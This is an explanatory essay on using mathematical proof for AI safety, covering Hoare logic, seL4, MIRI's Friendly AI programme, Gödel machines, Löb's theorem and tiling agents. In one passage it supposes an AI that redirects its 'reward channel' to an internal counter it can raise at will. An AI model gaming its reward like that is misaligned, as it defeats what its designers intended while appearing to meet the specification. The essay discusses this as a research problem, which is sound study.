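# Proofs of AI safety, from the AI's own code to its outputs and environment

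## What does a mathematical proof about a program establish?

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof, usually with a computer checking every step, to show that a program or other system meets a precise statement of what it must do. Computer scientists have worked on it since the 1960s, mostly for software in which a fault could have serious consequences. Some early theorists of AI safety hoped to prove that an AI would keep its goals through every rewrite of its own code, but nobody produced that proof. Researchers now apply proof to smaller things, such as the answers and code an AI produces, the actions it proposes (judged against a mathematical description of the world), and narrow properties of trained neural networks. How useful these proofs are depends on details that are easiest to see in ordinary programs.

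### Testing and proof

Programmers mostly come to trust a program by testing it, which means running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what they expected. Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) shows how few of the possible inputs such tests can cover. His university had a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers, which run up to about 134 million. There are 2^54 possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A practical test therefore samples a negligible share of the cases and may miss whole classes of awkward ones. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none, and that the only hope was to look inside the mechanism and reason about its structure.

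For programs, Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), supplied rules for that reasoning. He wrote P{Q}R for the claim that if statement P is true before program Q runs, statement R is true when Q finishes. P and R together form a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction:

```
r := x;  q := 0;
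while y ≤ r do (r := r − y;  q := 1 + q)
```

The remainder r starts at x and the quotient q starts at 0. While r is at least y, the program subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The specification is that at the end x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y.

The proof rests on the equation x = r + y × q. It is true at the start, when r is x and q is 0. Each pass through the loop keeps it true, because r falls by y while y × q rises by y. The loop can stop only when r is smaller than y. This argument covers every pair of natural numbers because it doesn't depend on their particular values. Hoare also wrote it out as a twelve-line formal proof, in which every line is an axiom or an established lemma, or follows from earlier lines by a stated rule.

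However, the theorem covers only runs that finish, as does any statement of the form P{Q}R. If y is 0, subtracting it changes nothing and the loop runs forever, but the theorem is still true. Hoare pointed out that his rules could not prove that a program stops, which requires a separate proof.

### A correct proof of the wrong program

A proof can establish that a program meets its specification, but the specification may not capture what someone wanted. Suppose someone wants a program that returns the larger of two natural numbers, a and b, and specifies only that the result must be at least a and at least b. A program that returns the maximum meets this specification, but so does one that returns a + b, because adding a natural number to another never makes it smaller. That one-line proof holds for infinitely many inputs, even though the second program returns 5 instead of 3 when given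 2 and 3.

The proof is correct, but the specification omitted a requirement its writer wanted, that the result equals a or b. With that requirement added, 5 is no longer a valid result for the inputs 2 and 3, so the adding program fails the specification. The two requirements together determine the answer, because a number that equals a or b and is at least as large as both must be the maximum.

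*ACSL Mini-Tutorial*, Prevosto's introduction to a language for attaching specifications to C programs, uses this two-clause specification to explain the difference between complete and partial specifications. A specification is complete if any program that meets it would be acceptable, and partial if it captures only some of what people want. Partial specifications are more common in practice. The tutorial also describes a routine that should put two stored numbers in order. If the specification requires only that the first number end up no larger than the second, a routine that overwrites both with 0 meets it. Even the two-clause specification of the maximum is partial for a real C program, because it doesn't forbid the function from changing other variables in memory.

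The one-line proof above also depends on a and b being natural numbers. Computers usually store whole numbers in a fixed amount of space, and Hoare considered a toy machine that has only the numbers 0 to 3 and wraps round after the last, so that 3 + 1 = 0. On that machine a + b can be smaller than a, so the proof no longer applies. A proof holds for the mathematical objects it describes, and someone has to establish separately that the machine behaves like them.

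### Checking a proof and finding one

A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows the rules. In a large checker, a small core called the kernel checks the steps, and the rest of the software helps people write proofs. The checking is mechanical. For instance, Hoare's axiom for assignments is a pattern of symbols, and a program can check whether a line fits the pattern without understanding what the line means.

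Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. The text of the division program doesn't show that x = r + y × q is the equation to look for, so somebody has to work that out. No general method can replace this step, because Church and Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) traces today's checkers back to that result, after which it was still possible for a person or a machine to construct a proof by any means and for a small trusted program to check it.

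Factoring is a simpler case of the same imbalance. Finding two factors of 8,051 by hand takes a lot of trial and error, but anyone can confirm 83 × 97 with one multiplication. Evidence that is much easier to check than to find is called a certificate, and a formal proof is one example. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, Ammann proposes using this imbalance on a large scale by leaving the search to AI and keeping the checker small.

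A proof can be useful even if its author is careless, hostile, or a language model that nobody understands, because the checker rejects any proof with a step that does not follow. The checker must be sound, meaning that it never accepts a false claim. An unsound checker is dangerous, whereas an overly strict one only wastes effort by rejecting good proofs.

A proof about a program still relies on a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean: the specification, the checker, the hardware and the assumptions built into the mathematical model. Specifications and checkers have both had errors. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions.

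### The seL4 kernel

To judge a guarantee, a reader needs to know what object the proof is about, what property it establishes, which cases it covers, and what it assumes. Nobody could answer these questions fully for most software, but the answers for seL4 are public and unusually detailed.

An operating-system kernel (different from the kernel of a proof checker) is the part of an operating system that runs with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what they believed to be the first proof of full correctness for a general-purpose kernel. They had designed the kernel to be small, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, a low-level language close to the hardware. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the verified part at 7,500 lines of C.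 Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines.

The property is functional correctness, which means that the C code does only what its specification allows. Klein and colleagues wrote an abstract specification of what each kernel operation does and a more detailed one of how it does it. They proved that the C code conforms to the detailed specification, and that the detailed specification conforms to the abstract one. For each proof, they showed that every step the more detailed version can take corresponds to a step the more abstract version permits. For example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler, which decides what runs next, pick any thread (a running strand of a program) that is ready to run, or idle. The detailed specification requires it to choose by priority, which is one of the choices the abstract specification permits. Much of the work went into proving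 more than 150 invariants, which are statements like x = r + y × q that stay true throughout. Together, these proofs imply that the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, as long as the assumptions hold.

Klein and colleagues accepted the cynic's point that such a proof only shows the code to have the same bugs as the specification, but answered that the abstract specification is easier to reason about because it is a third the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts. Researchers have since proved security properties of the specification itself, for example that the kernel can stop one application from altering another's data without permission. In August 2026 the verification company Proofcraft (2026) completed the proof for 64-bit Arm processors that the kernel also prevents unauthorised reading. These results narrow the gap between the specification and what people want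 from a kernel, but they cannot close it. Heiser (2026) observes in *seL4* that these expectations are informal, and that there is no formal way to prove that a specification matches them.

The proof covers every program that might run on the kernel, including faulty and malicious ones, because Klein and colleagues modelled user programs as able to make any change to the memory they can access. It does not cover every kernel configuration. In March 2026, Heiser reported that the verification still applied only to machines using a single processor core.

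In 2009, the seL4 proof assumed that the C compiler, the assembly code, about 1,200 lines of start-up code and the hardware were correct. A later tool proves, for some processors, that the compiled machine code matches the C, so the proof no longer has to assume that the compiler is correct on those processors. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the remaining assumptions are that the assembly and start-up code are correct, that the hardware works as modelled, and that devices with direct access to memory do not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets do not leak also assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can travel. The developers know this is false, because a program can learn things from how long operations take. They worry least about the proof checker, because its trusted core is small and a separate program can recheck its proofs.

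The kernel's later history fits this division. According to seL4's developers, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, while small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. This is the project's own count, but the defects found in unverified code suggest that the verified code's clean record is not due to a lack of scrutiny.

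Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and 9 into tools and reusable libraries, and it came to 200,000 lines, or roughly 3,500 printed pages. Early use and a port to another processor had turned up 16 defects in the C code, and the proof work uncovered 144 more. One new feature altered less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions that many other parts relied on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. The developers have kept the proofs up to date as the kernel has changed, and seL4's *Fact Sheet* now gives their length as 1.3 million lines. AI has since made such work far easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries.

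### Trained neural networks

The seL4 proof depended on how people write programs. Klein and colleagues could take the code one function at a time, state what had to be true before and after each, and combine the results. A trained neural network cannot be divided this way. It consists of a large table of numbers, many billions of them in a big language model, and a fairly short program that combines those numbers with an input to compute an output. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, set the numbers by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs did well on many examples. Engineers can specify and verify the short program much like any other, but nearly everything of interest about the network's behaviour depends on the table, and no part of the table comes with a specification.

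## What did early AI-safety theorists hope to prove about an AI?

The people who first hoped to prove an AI safe expected programmers to design it deliberately, in code that people understood, rather than train a network. They also expected the AI to improve itself by rewriting that code, and they wanted a proof that its goals would stay the same when it did.

### Friendly AI

Much of this programme came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the term "Friendly AI" for systems whose actions benefit people and do not harm them, however far the systems advance beyond human ability. This standard ruled out keeping the AI ignorant or limited, which might work for a while but would fail in the long term. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could constrain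 an AI by force, so the AI would have to keep its goals of its own accord.

Many people told Yudkowsky that a safe AI was impossible, because a capable AI could rewrite its code to remove any constraint. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), he replied that an AI able to do this would not necessarily have a motive to. He wrote that he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. Similarly, an AI would judge a proposed change to its goals by its current goals, and would usually reject it. But it could still damage its goals by mistake, and he turned to proof to prevent that.

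Yudkowsky's model was chip design. Nobody can patch a chip with 155 million transistors after it leaves the factory, so engineers prove the design correct first. The software of the time couldn't find such a proof alone, because the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially, and people make too many mistakes to check billions of steps. So a person chose each intermediate result, a theorem-proving program filled in the formal steps, and a simple verifier checked them. Yudkowsky suggested that an advanced AI might combine the abilities of the person and the programs when rewriting its own code, and so stay knowably stable through a large number of changes. He offered this as one possible way and did not work it out in detail.

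No general method can determine what an arbitrary program does, or even whether it multiplies two numbers correctly. The chapter's response to this well-known theoretical obstacle was that engineers avoid it by choosing designs they can understand. A civil engineer has to design one bridge that will carry 30 tons, not predict whether any given heap of girders will. This answer depends on somebody designing the AI to be understood. Yudkowsky warned that researchers might instead accumulate algorithms that worked without knowing why, which he regarded as one path to catastrophe. Today's large neural networks are much closer to what he warned about than to the chip.

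### A goal that survives rewriting

In *Technical definitions of FAI*, a post to the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky (2005) defined Friendliness as an invariant that one can prove a self-improving AI obeys. The invariant works like the equation in Hoare's division program, except that each pass through the loop is a rewrite of the AI and the statement that must stay true is about the AI's goal.

The most exact wording comes from Yudkowsky, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel later quoted it in *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010). In that wording, the aim was to prove that the AI will try to maximise a particular goal function given its beliefs, and that it will preserve "this entire property (including this clause)" as it modifies itself. Without the words in brackets, the proof might show only that the first AI pursues the goal and will build a successor that also pursues it. That successor might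 then build a third version with a different goal. If every version must preserve the whole property, including the requirement to preserve it, a proof about the first version covers all the later ones.

The proof would be about the AI's reasoning, which takes place inside a processor, where events are almost perfectly predictable. Yudkowsky said plainly that it would not prove a good outcome in the physical world. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) explained the difference with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Inspecting Deep Blue could not show that it would win, but might show that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. Similarly, an AI could satisfy the theorem and still do terrible damage because it had a false belief.

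The guarantee also depended on the chips behaving as their designer claimed, though Yudkowsky wanted to allow for some hardware errors and to require that no single flipped bit could destroy the system. The proof might also depend on Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, being consistent.

He pointed out that even if all these conditions were met, the theorem could be true but useless. Suppose the invariant is that the AI maximises its "reward channel", by which the programmers mean a big green button. The AI might redirect the channel to an internal counter that it can increase at will. The counter still fits the formal definition, so the theorem holds. The specification is at fault, as it was for the program that returned a + b, but the consequences could be far worse.

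The post therefore divided the work into four problems:

1. Describe a class of invariants that a self-improving AI can provably stay within.
2. Given one of these invariants, design an AI that proves it will follow it.
3. Find a reliable way to translate a human intention into an invariant.
4. Intend something good.

A proof about code could solve at most the first two. For the translation, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to examine the whole process that created it, including its fallible programmers, and to report anything a person would call a mistake. He hoped for near certainty about the code but perhaps 90% confidence about the translation, and he admitted that he was still working out how to do it.

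Yudkowsky at first expected the proof itself to be the easier part. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he called the problem of maintaining an invariant through self-modification "relatively straightforward" in theory, and said the hard part was finding a framework for invariants that would not automatically wipe out humanity. He and his colleagues later found that Löb's theorem, a result in logic, made the proof hard too.

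### How small risks add up

Yudkowsky wanted proof rather than careful testing because an AI might rewrite its own code many times. He and his colleagues wrote that it might have to make a million changes in a row without any of them being catastrophic. An AI can learn from an ordinary plan that fails and try again, but if a rewrite corrupts its goals, the new version has no reason to restore the old ones.

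If each rewrite has an independent chance p of going wrong, the chance that at least one of n rewrites goes wrong is

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

With p at one in a million, this gives:

| Number of rewrites | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | all but certain (the chance of escaping is about 1 in 10^434) |

Keeping the total risk over a billion rewrites to 1% would require a risk per rewrite of about one in 100 billion. Testing could hardly establish a figure that low. Even with perfectly representative tests, 95% confidence would require about 300 billion of them without a failure.

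Proof seemed to offer a way for an AI to rewrite itself many times without the risk of error adding up, because the steps of a proof do not fail independently. In a 2005 comment that MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) reproduces, Yudkowsky wrote that the critical property of a proof is that, if its axioms are consistent, ten thousand steps are as reliable as ten. He did not claim that proof gives certainty, since the axioms might be inconsistent. Likewise, if an AI proves each rewrite correct from the same axioms and with the same sound checker, a million rewrites rest on largely the same assumptions as one. Those assumptions may be wrong, but that risk does not grow with every rewrite. The risk of hardware faults does, so Yudkowsky wanted to deal with them separately.

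The table is based on the assumptions that failures are independent and that the risk per rewrite never falls. If the first rewrite had a one-in-a-million risk and each version of the AI halved the risk of the next, the total risk would stay below two in a million, however many rewrites there were. The arithmetic is therefore a good argument against accepting a constant risk, but a weaker argument that only proof can avoid one.

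### The Gödel machine

The clearest design for an AI that rewrites itself only after a proof came from a different research group. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a computer program that may change any part of its own software once it has proved that the change is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formal mathematical statements can refer to themselves. It works as follows:

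1. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, which may be mediocre, and a second program that searches for proofs. It also stores a set of axioms. These describe the hardware, the starting software, whatever is known about the environment, the cost of each operation, and a utility function u, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
2. The searcher tries out many small programs that write proofs and propose new software. The machine lets them add only valid steps to a proof.
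3. The searcher is looking for a theorem of one particular form, which compares switching to the proposed software at some time t with not switching:

```
u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t)
```

4. When it finds one, the machine checks that time t has not already passed, waits for it, and hands control to the new software. That software may then rewrite almost everything, including the proof searcher and the axioms.

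One of Schmidhuber's example tasks is to prove or disprove a mathematical conjecture, with a reward of 1/t for taking time t. Suppose the machine finds a way to double the speed of a routine that would otherwise need another ten billion steps, and making the change takes a million steps. The change saves almost five billion steps, so the reward will be higher. The machine doesn't have to calculate the exact expected reward with or without the change, as long as it can prove which is larger.

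Schmidhuber proved that, provided the axioms are consistent, the machine would not settle for the first improvement it found and miss a better one. A proposed change has to beat the value of not switching, which already includes any better rewrite the machine might find by continuing to search. The same reasoning covers later rewrites, because the theorem compares everything that would follow from switching with everything that would follow from waiting.

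The machine can replace its utility function, but only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the old one. This requirement implements Yudkowsky's argument about the pill, and it protects whatever goal the designer wrote down, good or bad. Schmidhuber noted that in some environments the machine would earn the most reward by performing one simple action forever, as fast as possible. It might then use a valid proof to justify deleting most of its own software, including the proof searcher.

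Schmidhuber also acknowledged the machine's limits. Gödel had shown that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore improvements that would help if it cannot prove that they would. A real machine must also ignore those whose proofs it can't find in time. The search is optimal only in the sense that it is slower than the best proof-writing program by a constant factor, which can be enormous. In one version, the searcher gives longer programs less time. With ten possible instructions, a program 50 instructions long would get about one part in 10^50 of the total. Yudkowsky and colleagues listed Gödel machines among the "theoretical toy systems" that researchers could build on.

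### Goertzel's fixed architecture

Goertzel considered the Gödel machine infeasible and suggested a weaker requirement. He called an AI "steadfast" if it keeps pursuing the same goals over a long period, and he thought this would be much easier to prove if some parts of the AI could never change.

In Goertzel's design, a searcher looks for new programs to run the AI, and a predictor estimates what kind of future each would lead to. A goal evaluator outside the AI scores those futures. A fixed master program then installs the candidate with the best expected score, and replaces the searcher and predictor when better ones are found. A fixed tester rates predictors by how well they would have forecast events in the AI's recorded past. The evaluator's goals include preserving this whole arrangement. The title of Goertzel's post comes from a friend's joke that such an AI needs a traditional Chinese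 parent to watch it from outside and keep reminding it of its original goals.

Goertzel conjectured that the AI would provably keep this architecture while pursuing its goal, as long as the evaluator worked correctly and nobody tampered with the hardware. He got partway through a proof but published only the conjecture. Even if he was right, the result depends heavily on the evaluator, which has to score possible futures correctly in a world that the AI itself is changing. If another evaluator supervises it, someone has to show that the second one is reliable too. Goertzel accepted this. He suspected that building an evaluator that could update the goal as the world changed, while keeping to its spirit, was the really hard problem, rather than preserving a formally defined goal.

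### The charge of naivety

Many critics saw the programme as a naive search for certainty. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* discusses a critique by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky imagined the Singularity Institute switching on an AI that it had tried to make Friendly, and put the chance of a disastrous outcome at over 90%. He quoted Wei Dai's fear that people would prove a design safe and then discover that the proof was wrong or used the wrong formal definition of safety. Dai added that this happens a lot in cryptography.

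Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, agreed with much of this in the institute's 2013 article and took his examples from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption scheme was as hard as factoring a large number. Nobody had proved that factoring is hard, and Rabin's proof did not cover an attacker who tricks the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that such an attacker could break the scheme much more easily. In 2007 the inventors of a new type of digital signature published a four-page proof of its security, but the proof was wrong, and two years later other researchers showed how to break the scheme. A proof checker would probably have caught the error in the 2007 proof, but it could not have identified the attack that Rabin's proof left out.

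Muehlhauser concluded that nobody could build an AI that was "provably friendly" in the strongest sense, because both the specification and the proof might contain mistakes. He expected the specification to be harder to get right than a security specification, because it involves a lot of philosophy. MIRI staff therefore tried to avoid the phrase "provably friendly", and he described proofs as a source of extra confidence that complements testing. He also thought it might be enough to verify only the top layer of an AI's control system, an idea similar to Goertzel's.

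The critics' misunderstanding was partly excusable. Muehlhauser at first could not find Yudkowsky using the phrase "provably Friendly", but a reader later sent him several similar phrases. In 2008 Yudkowsky had written of "provably correct Friendly AI", and had said that modifying an AI with provable precision was the only way he could see to aim it narrowly enough. The 2013 article summarized MIRI's message as saying that an AI proved correct might work, whereas one without a proof "definitely won't work". The first claim is modest and easy to defend, but the second depends on the assumption that errors keep accumulating unless a proof stops them, which the article does not establish.

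### The 2015 research priorities

Engineers outside this small circle also worried about how to verify autonomous systems. MIRI (2014) quoted an assessment that such systems were becoming too complex for anyone to test every state and input. It also cited a 2010 US Air Force report, which said that only fairly low levels of autonomy could be certified, for lack of suitable verification methods.

In 2015 Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark brought these concerns together in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and the paper presented verification as a subject for the whole field. It distinguished verification from validity, which concerns unwanted behaviour by systems that meet their formal constraints.

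For the near term, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark proposed running AI on verified software such as seL4 and then verifying the design of the AI itself. They thought this would be easiest if engineers built the AI from separate components, such as a predictive model, a utility function and a learning element, and could combine guarantees about the parts into a guarantee about the whole. Robots are harder to verify than ordinary software, because designers know how the computer behaves but know the robot's surroundings only partly. The three researchers suggested that it might be practical to verify that a system acts correctly given the knowledge it has, a restriction Yudkowsky had also placed on his own proof. Systems that learn were harder still to verify, because the available statistical guarantees mostly applied to unrealistically simple settings and even there required impractically large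 amounts of data.

The paper's long-term priorities included self-modification, the problem of verifying systems that extend or improve themselves many times in succession. The paper warned that a sufficiently powerful formal system has no obvious way to establish that a similar system is reliable without becoming inconsistent. To trust its successor's proofs, an AI would need to do something very similar, and the paper said it was not yet clear whether or how anyone could overcome the difficulty.

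## Why was that proof never produced?

The difficulty Russell, Dewey and Tegmark described in 2015 comes from Löb's theorem. Theorists found partial ways around it, but nobody could write down the goal the AI was supposed to preserve. Researchers also began training AI systems instead of designing them, so there was no design to prove anything about.

### An agent that builds its successor

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares of MIRI, 2014) uses a simple agent to explain the logical difficulty. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a component called the suggester, which may be very clever but doesn't have to be trusted. The suggester proposes an action together with a proof, in some formal system T, that the action's expected result is at least as good as the default's. If the proof is valid, the agent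 takes the proposed action; otherwise it takes the default. Anyone who believes that T proves only true statements can see that this agent should never do worse than its default.

Suppose the suggester proposes building a successor with the same design but a better suggester. The agent needs a proof that this is at least as good as doing nothing. It can't get one by working out everything the successor will do, because an agent that could predict a smarter agent's actions in detail would already be as smart. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises later work by Fallenstein and Soares, calls this the Vingean principle. Reasoning about a smarter successor without predicting its particular actions is called Vingean reflection.

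The agent therefore has to argue, as an outside observer would, that the successor takes an action only after proving that it is good, and that whatever the successor proves is true. If the successor also uses T, the agent must show within T that T's proofs are reliable.

### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb published the theorem that rules this out in 1955. Write □P for "P has a proof in T". The agent wants T to prove □P → P, meaning "if P is provable, then P is true", for every statement P. Löb's theorem applies to any T that includes basic arithmetic:

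```
If T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.
```

In words, T can prove that a proof of P would be reliable only if it can already prove P.

The derivation uses a statement that refers to itself. Gödel's methods make it possible to construct a statement L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". T can then prove each of these lines in turn:

```
1.  L ↔ (□L → P)       by the construction of L
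2.  □L → □(□L → P)     a proof of L gives a proof of its equivalent
3.  □L → □□L           if L has a proof, T can prove that it has one
4.  □L → □P            from 2 and 3
5.  □P → P             the assumption of trust
6.  □L → P             from 4 and 5
7.  L                  from 1 and 6
8.  □L                 because lines 1 to 7 are a proof of L
9.  P                  from 6 and 8
```

The argument doesn't depend on what P means. If T has line 5 for every statement, P can be "0 = 1", and T proves that too. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the agent could find a formally valid proof in favour of any action, however destructive.

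An agent can avoid this by using a standard system such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which does not include line 5 for every statement. But then it cannot complete the argument for building a successor, even an obviously safe one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, named this the Löbian obstacle. Their "tiling" agents approve building very similar agents, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

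Fallenstein and Soares also described a version of the problem that needs no formal logic, the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each moment it can press the button or wait, and if it waits it will be in the same situation a moment later. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have a sound argument that the button will eventually get pressed, so waiting is fine. Every later self reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed. An agent using ZFC cannot trust its later self's argument, so it presses the button at once. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents the endless waiting, and a remedy that simply restores trust may bring the paradox back.

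The Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after a proof, has the same difficulty: it cannot prove that a successor using the same axioms is consistent. Fallenstein and Soares found a further problem in its rule that a rewrite must be strictly better than not switching, which means continuing to run the current proof checker. If the axioms were inconsistent, that checker might accept a faulty argument for what happened to be the best possible action. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that any rewrite is better than not switching. Schmidhuber's theorem that the machine makes only the best rewrites may still be true, but it may apply to few rewrites.

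### Partial remedies

The simplest remedy in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper is to give each successor a weaker formal system. Let T0 be ZFC, let T1 be T0 plus the axiom that whatever T0 proves is true, let T2 be T1 plus the same axiom about T1, and so on. An agent using T7 can then trust a successor that uses T6, but after seven rewrites it reaches T0 and cannot justify another. An agent that started with T1,000,000 could make the million rewrites that Yudkowsky had in mind, but no more, and each version would reason in a weaker system than the one before. To show that these systems are consistent, logicians must also assume slightly more than ZFC, namely that a certain very large infinite set exists.

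Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of systems in which each one trusts the next, but only for statements of the form "for every time t, X is true", where a computer could check X at each t. In a world that a computer could simulate, "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world" has this form. "Someone will eventually press the button" does not, because no finite period of waiting could refute it, so the agent can't use a successor's promise to press the button as a reason to wait. To fit an agent's general goals into this form, Fallenstein and Soares had to give rewards less weight the further in the future they came.

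Another remedy, called Marcello's Waterfall after Herreshoff, lets the agent believe that its future self will achieve the goal. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems, notes that this belief leads to the procrastination paradox. Parametric polymorphism avoids the paradox. Roughly, the agent proves only that its plan works for some unspecified number of steps, and accepts a successor's proof for one step fewer. According to MIRI's *New paper*, Kumar and Fallenstein planned to build toy agents that reason in a related way inside a proof checker.

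Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not block agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties, but Demski and colleagues later sketched the first basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. Avoiding the theorem isn't enough by itself, since an earlier probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and others had almost the same procrastination paradox as the proof-based ones.

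The logical obstacle was serious but perhaps not permanent. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in its *2018 Update* that he had stumbled on a solution to the original tiling problem and that a paper would appear eventually. He and Fallenstein had also conceded in 2015 that real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They studied proofs because these were the best available model of how an agent might reason about a smarter one.

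### The missing goal

Even a complete solution to the tiling problem would have shown only how an agent could preserve a goal that somebody had already written down. Fallenstein and Soares's agent has a function that gives the expected utility of each action after each observation. They assumed that the agent had a definition of this function in the language of set theory, and that the definition included nearly everything the agent knew about the world. This is reasonable in a paper about logic, since the argument works for any such function, but someone would have to supply the definition to use the theorem in a real AI.

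Even the modest example "the AI does not destroy the world" would need a mathematical description of the world, of the AI's effects on it, and of what counts as destruction. Goals that cover what people want are harder to formalise. Taylor et al. (2016) reported that naive attempts to specify such objectives formally usually produce functions that turn out to reward unintended behaviour, and cited Russell's remark that human values are "at best" very difficult to pin down. MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, treated specifying values as a separate problem from Vingean reflection, and progress on one did not bring progress on the other.

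By 2018 Soares thought that concepts more basic than human values also lacked definitions. A theorem about an AI's goal needs a definition of what it means for a system to have a goal, and he wrote that he could not explain "optimization" or "aiming" without risking nonsense. One of his examples was the difference between a system that reasons about a Go board and one that reasons about the real world, which matters for safety because a system that considers only the board has no plans for anything else. The difference seems to depend on whether the system contains a small model of reality, but Soares could not say what would count as one. The seL4 team could write a specification because computer scientists already had exact concepts of memory, permissions and threads, while MIRI was still looking for the equivalent concepts.

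### From written to trained AI

A proof about an AI's goals also has to refer to parts of the AI's design, such as its goal or its rule for when to act. In one step of Fallenstein and Soares's argument, the agent inspects its successor's source code and concludes that the successor will either act on a valid proof or take its default action. The Gödel machine stores its utility function as an explicit formula, so its proofs can refer to that function. The source code of a trained network contains neither a goal nor a rule for when to act.

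Training also makes it harder to prove that a successor is safe. A designed AI would write its successor's code and could reason about that code before running it. A trained model's behaviour depends on numbers that don't exist until training ends, so a proof made in advance would have to cover every set of numbers that training might produce. Waiting until training ends would mean starting the proof from the numbers, which come without a specification.

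Writing down the goal would not be enough for a proof, because training a system towards a goal does not guarantee that the system will pursue it. MIRI's update compares training with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who use birth control. A proof would have to connect the training goal with whatever the finished network pursues, and nobody knows how to state formally what a network pursues.

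Some of the theorists had expected AI to develop this way. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* records a 2013 discussion in which Muehlhauser said that the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He thought people who planned for safety from the start would build something very different. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, asked whether a Friendly AI could include a vision system trained by statistical methods. Yudkowsky was happy with that, provided people understood the learning algorithm and the system only supplied information. He was much more worried about learned components that chose actions, and most of all about those that decided how the AI would modify itself. He thought a Friendly AI could include safe parts, but that nobody could add a Friendly architecture to a large existing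 AI.

Today's AI agents typically use one trained network to interpret information, make plans, choose actions and write code. That network now makes the decisions for which Yudkowsky wanted the most rigour.

This does not by itself rule out Fallenstein and Soares's design. The suggester could be a trained network, since an ordinary program would check its proofs and nobody would have to trust the network itself. But the proofs would still have to be about the consequences of actions, which would require a formal description of the world and of what makes one outcome better than another. For this design, the lack of that description is the more basic obstacle.

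### MIRI's change of direction

In MIRI's 2018 update, Soares described its theoretical work as an attempt at "deconfusion", meaning learning to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. Solutions to problems such as tiling were meant to help future developers clearly understand the problem of building a safe AI, not to tell them directly how to build one. This was a more modest aim than Yudkowsky's in 2005, when he wanted a theorem about a particular AI.

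MIRI still wanted to design an AI that people could understand. In 2017 it had started a second line of research to find an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training networks. Soares expected that an advanced AI built on the same principles as the systems of 2018 would be "too opaque to align in practice". The new methods were meant to be as widely applicable as gradient descent and much easier to understand, but they did not have to be as fast or efficient. MIRI kept the technical details private, so outsiders could not judge how close it came to finding them.

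Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. They had also been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought general AI might arrive. He was describing the 2017 research, not the earlier work on logic, which some MIRI researchers continued. But the failed project had been MIRI's main attempt to create the kind of AI that a proof would need.

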